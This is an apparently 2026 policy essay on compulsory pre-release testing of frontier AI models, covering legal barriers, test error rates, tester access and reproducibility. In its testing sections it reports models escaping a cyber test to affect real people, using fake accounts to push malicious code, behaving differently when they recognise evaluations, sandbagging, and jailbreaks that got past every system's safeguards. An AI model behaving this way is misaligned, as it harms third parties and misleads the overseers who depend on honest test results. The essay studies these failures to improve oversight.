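UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model for testing, and the British government has shown little urgency about giving it one. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first. On November 30 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents.

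This order makes some sense, because the leading developers are mostly American and a company that disliked a British test could launch in Britain last. But a G20 agreement could take years, and the institute's access remains fragile in the meantime. That autumn, the White House asked American developers to hold back new models. Parliament could pass a short law requiring developers to give the institute access before they launch a frontier model in Britain, and leave the question of blocking releases for later. This would cover most major releases and give Burnham a working example to show other governments.

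### The case for a mandate

Supporters of compulsory testing argue that it would reduce the competitive pressure to rush. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally because it feared that less careful rivals would set the pace. If every leading developer had to complete the same test, none would lose customers to the others by waiting for it. Opponents can reply that an American law does little to slow a laboratory in Beijing, so the pressure would remain. It would be weaker, though, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for many of the same American customers, and Hassabis's plan would make foreign developers pass the same test to sell in the United States.

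In the United States, nobody outside the company now has clear authority to stop a dangerous release. Even the order against Fable 5 relied on a disputed reading of export law. The best argument against requiring tests is that liability already gives companies a strong reason to prevent disasters they would have to pay for, which is how the law handles most products. Liability works less well for the worst cases because, as Khan points out, a payment after a biological attack does not undo the attack. The damage could also exceed everything the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it account for the full risk.

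A statute could also lead to more even treatment of companies than in June 2026, when officials took one company's model off the market and limited another's launch without published criteria. Anthropic proposes that the agency hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards. Phrases such as "significant risk" would probably write the officials' discretion into the statute, but a developer could ask a judge whether the agency had applied the phrase to its rivals in the same way.

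### The case against

Some of the necessary tests do not exist yet. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. She also warns that if Congress overrode state laws before the federal tests were ready, companies would for a time face neither. Supporters can reply that a law could require developers to test for all the main dangers and publish what they find, but block release only in the clearest cases. This is the most convincing answer, and for now it favours requiring developers to run the tests over requiring them to pass.

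Critics also doubt that officials could keep up. According to Khan, the House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, around seven to ten times its recent funding. She expects CAISI to spend most of the money on scarce experts and classified facilities, because running a test needs far less computing power than training a model. She argues that government staff could do the evaluations themselves because there are only about five leading developers, and that this might be quicker than building a private industry of certified assessors. However, most qualified recruits would come from the companies and might hope to return. Conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before officials take industry jobs would reduce this problem, but OpenAI's blueprint includes neither.

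The biggest companies are themselves proposing a mandate, so it is hard to dismiss the worry that it would protect them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Thresholds spare small firms, and the FRONTIER Act's verifier requirement would apply only to companies that had spent at least $10 billion. Yet Khan compares OpenAI's requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. She thinks the tests matter more than the fees, because a company that helps write the benchmark helps decide what counts as dangerous. An agency could limit this influence by publishing its methods, having outsiders check them and keeping the final say over the wording.

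A president with the power to block a model could use it to punish a critic or help a donor. Supporters reply that officials already have this power in practice, so a statute would limit it. That is true only if the statute also stops officials from restricting models by other means. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future Secretary might still use export law and cite a different reason, such as access by foreign armies, as Howard Lutnick did in his letter to Anthropic.

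Open and foreign models are the hardest to bring under a release test. Hassabis would include both. The government could forbid American cloud companies to host a model that had failed, but it could not stop people from downloading the weights from a server abroad and running them at home. Supporters can answer that the most capable models are closed and American, so testing them would cover new dangers first and give hospitals, banks and software makers time to prepare before open models caught up. That is a good reason to test leading models early, but it does little to justify keeping a model off the market long after open models have matched it.

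### What US law allows

A president can't create a compulsory licence by executive order alone, because federal agencies have only the powers that Congress and the Constitution give them. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. A rule that kept leading AI models off the market would probably count as such a decision, so a testing mandate based on export law or another old statute would be vulnerable in court. The government has more freedom over what it buys, and could adopt much of OpenAI's purchasing rule without a new law.

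A private standards body also raises a legal problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the firm was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body could not exercise that power alone. Hassabis's body could run the tests, but a federal agency would probably need the chance to review any decision to bar a developer from the market before it took effect. This review would also give developers the appeal that his plan lacks.

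Free speech law is a less settled obstacle to compulsory testing. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get official permission before they speak or publish. Developers could argue that a model's code and answers are speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech.

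The US government's best argument is that it would regulate what a model can do, such as break into a computer, rather than the ideas it expresses. That argument would support a test of hacking skill much better than a test of opinions. A mandatory test like China's, which penalises answers that harm the national image, would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States.

If the courts treated a release test as a prior restraint, its procedure would matter a lot. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must go to court to justify a ban, that any restraint before the ruling must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly. Three years later it rejected a Chicago film ordinance under which 50 to 57 days could pass before a case reached a judge. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue for each remedy comes closest to these rules. The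 FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary, but an order can take effect before a hearing, and the developer has to request one. Its 45-day provisional orders would therefore be more open to challenge.

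## How much weight a test result can bear

If test results are often wrong, a law that lets officials block a model because of them will work badly, and a company that runs the same tests by choice will have the same problem. A score shows how one version of a model performed on particular tasks, with particular tools and a limited number of attempts. To make a decision from that score, someone has to judge what a more skilled user could get from the model, how much harm that could cause and how much risk is acceptable.

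Anthropic's strictest promises apply if AI has plausibly doubled the speed of AI progress. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed. More careful measurement might narrow the range, but Anthropic would still have to decide what "plausibly" means when the best guess is just below double.

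### False alarms and missed dangers

A test can flag a harmless model or pass a dangerous one. How much a flag means depends on how often the test makes each mistake, and also on how common dangerous models are. Imagine 100 models, 5 of them dangerous, and a test that catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

dangerous models flagged: 80% of 5 = 4

harmless models flagged: 10% of 95 = 9.5

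share of flagged models that are dangerous: 4 ÷ 13.5 ≈ 30%

If 5 of 100 models are dangerous, a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones will flag 13 or 14 models. Only 4 of those will be dangerous, and the test will miss one dangerous model. If 50 of the 100 models were dangerous, the same test would flag 45, and 40 of those would be dangerous. The test is useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but when dangerous models are as rare as in the first case, a flagged model is more likely to be safe than dangerous.

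These error rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for tests of catastrophic danger. To measure them, researchers would need models they already knew to be dangerous or harmless. For narrower questions, they can check a test against known cases. The AI Security Institute built a program to detect models that cheat in its tests, adjusted it to reduce false alarms, and checked it against cheating that people had identified by hand. The institute still treats its counts as lower bounds because the program may miss some cases.

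### What a clean record can prove

Testers often report that they tried many times to make a model fail and never succeeded. If a model's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

If a model doesn't fail in any of 300 trials, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, it would fail 10,000 times in a million dangerous requests. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials without a failure, so testers would need about 30,000 such trials to show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tries.

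The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testing 300 rewordings of one question provides less evidence than testing 300 different questions. Attackers also choose their methods deliberately, and once they find one that works, they can keep using it.

Testers need far fewer trials to discover a common problem than to rule out a rare one. In July 2026, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%) the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%, and even 11% would be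 alarming. If the true rate was 21%, AISI would have had roughly a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong had it stopped after five runs.

### Getting the best out of a model

When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out, a process researchers call elicitation. The number of attempts matters a lot. If a model succeeds at a hacking task 5% of the time, a single attempt will usually fail. An attacker who could tell when an attempt had worked would have a 40% chance of success within 10 attempts and 99% within 100.

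*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of the institute's hacking tests, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 of the 32 steps of a simulated network attack in the best of its ten attempts. Results also varied considerably with how much computation each model could use. Retries help an attacker less in biology, where one failed experiment can waste weeks.

Safeguard tests depend on effort in the same way. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past every system's safeguards. A team with only one hour would probably have reported the newer model as secure. "No jailbreak found" is therefore informative only if the testers also state how long they looked, how skilled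 they were and what help they had.

### What outside testers can see

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for outside testers, which combine access to the model, information about it and time:

| Level | What the tester gets | What becomes easier to detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Black-box | The model's answers and written reasoning, including from versions without refusals or filters; basic information; at least 20 business days | Obvious jailbreaks, abilities that good prompting brings out, and refusals that look like inability |
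| 2. Grey-box | Also the probabilities behind the answers, the filters' responses, and the ability to retrain the model on the tester's own data; details of the developer's test methods | Unlikely but dangerous answers, abilities that retraining brings back, and weak points in the filters |
| 3. White-box | Also the model's internal calculations, which the tester can inspect and change; the developer's full test reports; more than 20 business days | Backdoors, hidden behaviour and signs that a model is holding back |

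Grey-box access can greatly reduce the sampling a tester needs. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a black-box tester needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. A grey-box tester who already has the answer in mind can calculate its probability directly. Neither method reliably finds a backdoor, because the tester doesn't know which trigger to try.

Charnock and colleagues suggest the third level when a release depends on the result. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model. Developers have reasons to be wary, since deep access could help someone copy the model and a longer test could delay its launch. Controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and work on the developer's premises would reduce the risk of copying but not the risk of delay.

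Evaluators' access often falls well short of the first level. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and Apollo Research, another testing group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR (2026) reported in September that it had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR worked without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary.

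Two months later, METR (2026) published a similar summary for Mythos 5.2. Ten days with a model cannot show how fast a whole company's research is moving. For its broader view of how far AI had automated research at Anthropic, METR referred readers to a separate assessment, which was based on much more internal information and is the source of the 1.9 estimate.

### Models that recognise a test

An alignment evaluation examines whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for instance when it has a chance to deceive someone. The result is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

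In some of those 96% of cases, the model may have raised the possibility that it was being tested and then behaved as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines an Anthropic measure that is closer to behaviour. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity during an automated audit, and a judge scores how strongly awareness of being tested affected what the model did. The readings connected this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

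The missing estimate could matter a little or a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaved in 1% of audit conversations, and awareness of being tested prevented all misbehaviour in 43% of them. The rate in the other conversations would be about 1.8% (1 ÷ 0.57). If those conversations were typical, the correction would be modest. But the model may be best at recognising tests that offer a strong temptation to misbehave. In that case, the audit would not show how it behaves in the most important situations when it doesn't suspect a test.

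In UK AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about whether this was due to improved training or to the models detecting that they were being tested. One way to find out would be to run the same task several times, changing only the clues that reveal it is a test.

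Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thinks the situation is artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated repeats of the incident, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a problem. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model suspected a test, because the suspicion may be why it behaved well.

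A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises UK AISI's findings from late 2025. Models could sometimes sandbag when testers told them to, but UK AISI found no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations of its assessment that the company's models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

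### From biology questions to laboratory work

A model can look safer than it is if testers fail to draw out its full abilities or if it recognizes that it is being tested. Knowledge tests can make it look more dangerous than it is, because carrying out an experiment takes more than correct answers. Hong and colleagues studied this gap in their trial of 153 novices. Of these, 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

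The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols or teaching. The AI models ran without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Only nine people completed the three core tasks, four of them with AI. The other results slightly favour the AI group. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a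 plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success less likely, had no effect or more than doubled the chance of it.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants' records help explain why high benchmark scores did not lead to much more success. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner may not recognise such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Some people may also have used the models poorly, as about 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. However, those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

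The trial is good evidence that question-and-answer tests overstated how much mid-2025 models could help beginners. It doesn't show what an expert could do with them, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 included an exercise with more skilled participants, some of them experts on viruses that infect bacteria. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz asked what score would have crossed Anthropic's higher biology threshold. If a company doesn't specify that score in advance, it can interpret almost any result as falling just short. China's chatbot rules do set pass marks in advance, but for acceptable answers rather than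 dangerous abilities.

### Making results easier to check

Outsiders can't judge a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful requests unless they know what the requests were and how the developer graded the answers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers would publish enough detail for others to repeat a test if publishing it was safe. Otherwise, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the evidence. Researchers who couldn't allow either could still mention the result, but not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or fit for release.

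Many of the most important claims appear in companies' own documents, which a conference can't control, but a regulator could apply the same rule to them. The last part of the rule is especially useful because it lets a developer protect a secret without getting full credit for evidence that nobody else has seen. Ordinary mistakes are another reason to let others check. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The card had described a grading change that the company had not yet made when it ran the tests behind one set of published scores, an error that readers could not have discovered from the scores.

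Common standards would make results from different companies comparable. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a finding that differences in reported jailbreak rates often come from how each team measures success rather than how good its attacks are. Shared software helps, and in June 2026 the AI Security Institute announced it was making parts of its testing tools public. Sharing test questions is riskier because developers can train their models on them, which is why Hassabis wants his proposed standards body to keep its tests secret.

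Secret tests can have their own problems. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, news media and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models made the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator, and in others fixed rules did. In the language-model runs, replacing public tests with private ones narrowed the gap between test scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on 3. One of the three tested clinical reasoning. Its private version gave less credit for medical knowledge and more for general reasoning, which the simulated developers were already good at, so scores rose but customer satisfaction did not.

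The simulation shows what follows from the researchers' assumptions about what customers wanted and how the private tests differed from the public ones, so the result doesn't mean that 3 in 13 real secret tests would backfire. The researchers state that the simulation "predicts no real market". It also leaves out companies' internal tests for dangerous abilities, and it may not apply where a regulator must approve each release. Still, it gives evaluators a reason to check that a secret test measures the same skill as the public test it replaces.

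Independent assessments can expose errors that a developer has overlooked, sometimes while the developer is still preparing for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search that found three break-ins by the company's models missed a set of test transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth break-in. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. An assessor who can ask for complete records is therefore a better check than one who receives a summary. Outsiders also make mistakes, and all four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

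Monitoring after release can reveal failures too rare to find in a laboratory. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests has a 3% chance of appearing in 300 trials, but would appear about 100 times in a million requests. California uses crash data from driverless cars in this way, although misuse of a chatbot is harder to notice than a crash. Monitoring works best for frequent harms that people can recover from, and is a poor substitute for testing when a single failure could kill thousands.

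### Which mistake costs more

If the only consequence of a result is publication, the developer can correct a mistaken warning later with fairly little harm. False reassurance may do more harm, because customers and other developers may rely on it and stop looking for the problem. A published result should therefore include the number of attempts, the level of access and any sign that the model recognised the test. An uncertain warning is still worth publishing if readers can see how uncertain it is.

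When a result triggers a safeguard, missing a dangerous model is usually worse than restricting a safe one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and that it expected its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests. The harm from these mistaken blocks grows with the number of people who lose something useful.

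A false alarm matters much more when the result triggers a ban. A second test can help, and the best way to combine the two depends on the consequence. Using the same 100 models, and a second test with the same error rates as the first:

| When to act | Dangerous models caught, out of 5 | Harmless models flagged, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| The first test flags the model | 4 | 9.5 |
| Either test flags the model | 4.8 | About 18 |
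| Both tests flag the model | 3.2 | About 1 |

Acting on either test alone makes sense for a safeguard that imposes little burden, while a long ban should normally require both. These figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent, but a model that detects one test may well detect the other. A second test of a different kind, such as a laboratory trial after a set of written questions, is therefore worth more than a near copy of the first.

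A ban can be justified even when the regulator isn't nearly certain that a model is dangerous. Banning every model that the first test flagged would stop 4 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones. This is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a mistaken ban (9.5 ÷ 4), a threshold that is easily met if the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands. But a ban prevents less harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, as the comparison with weaker models suggested for Fable 5. A short hold with a fixed end date is far less disruptive than a lasting ban, so a regulator could reasonably impose one after a single flag while testers with deeper access re-examine the model.
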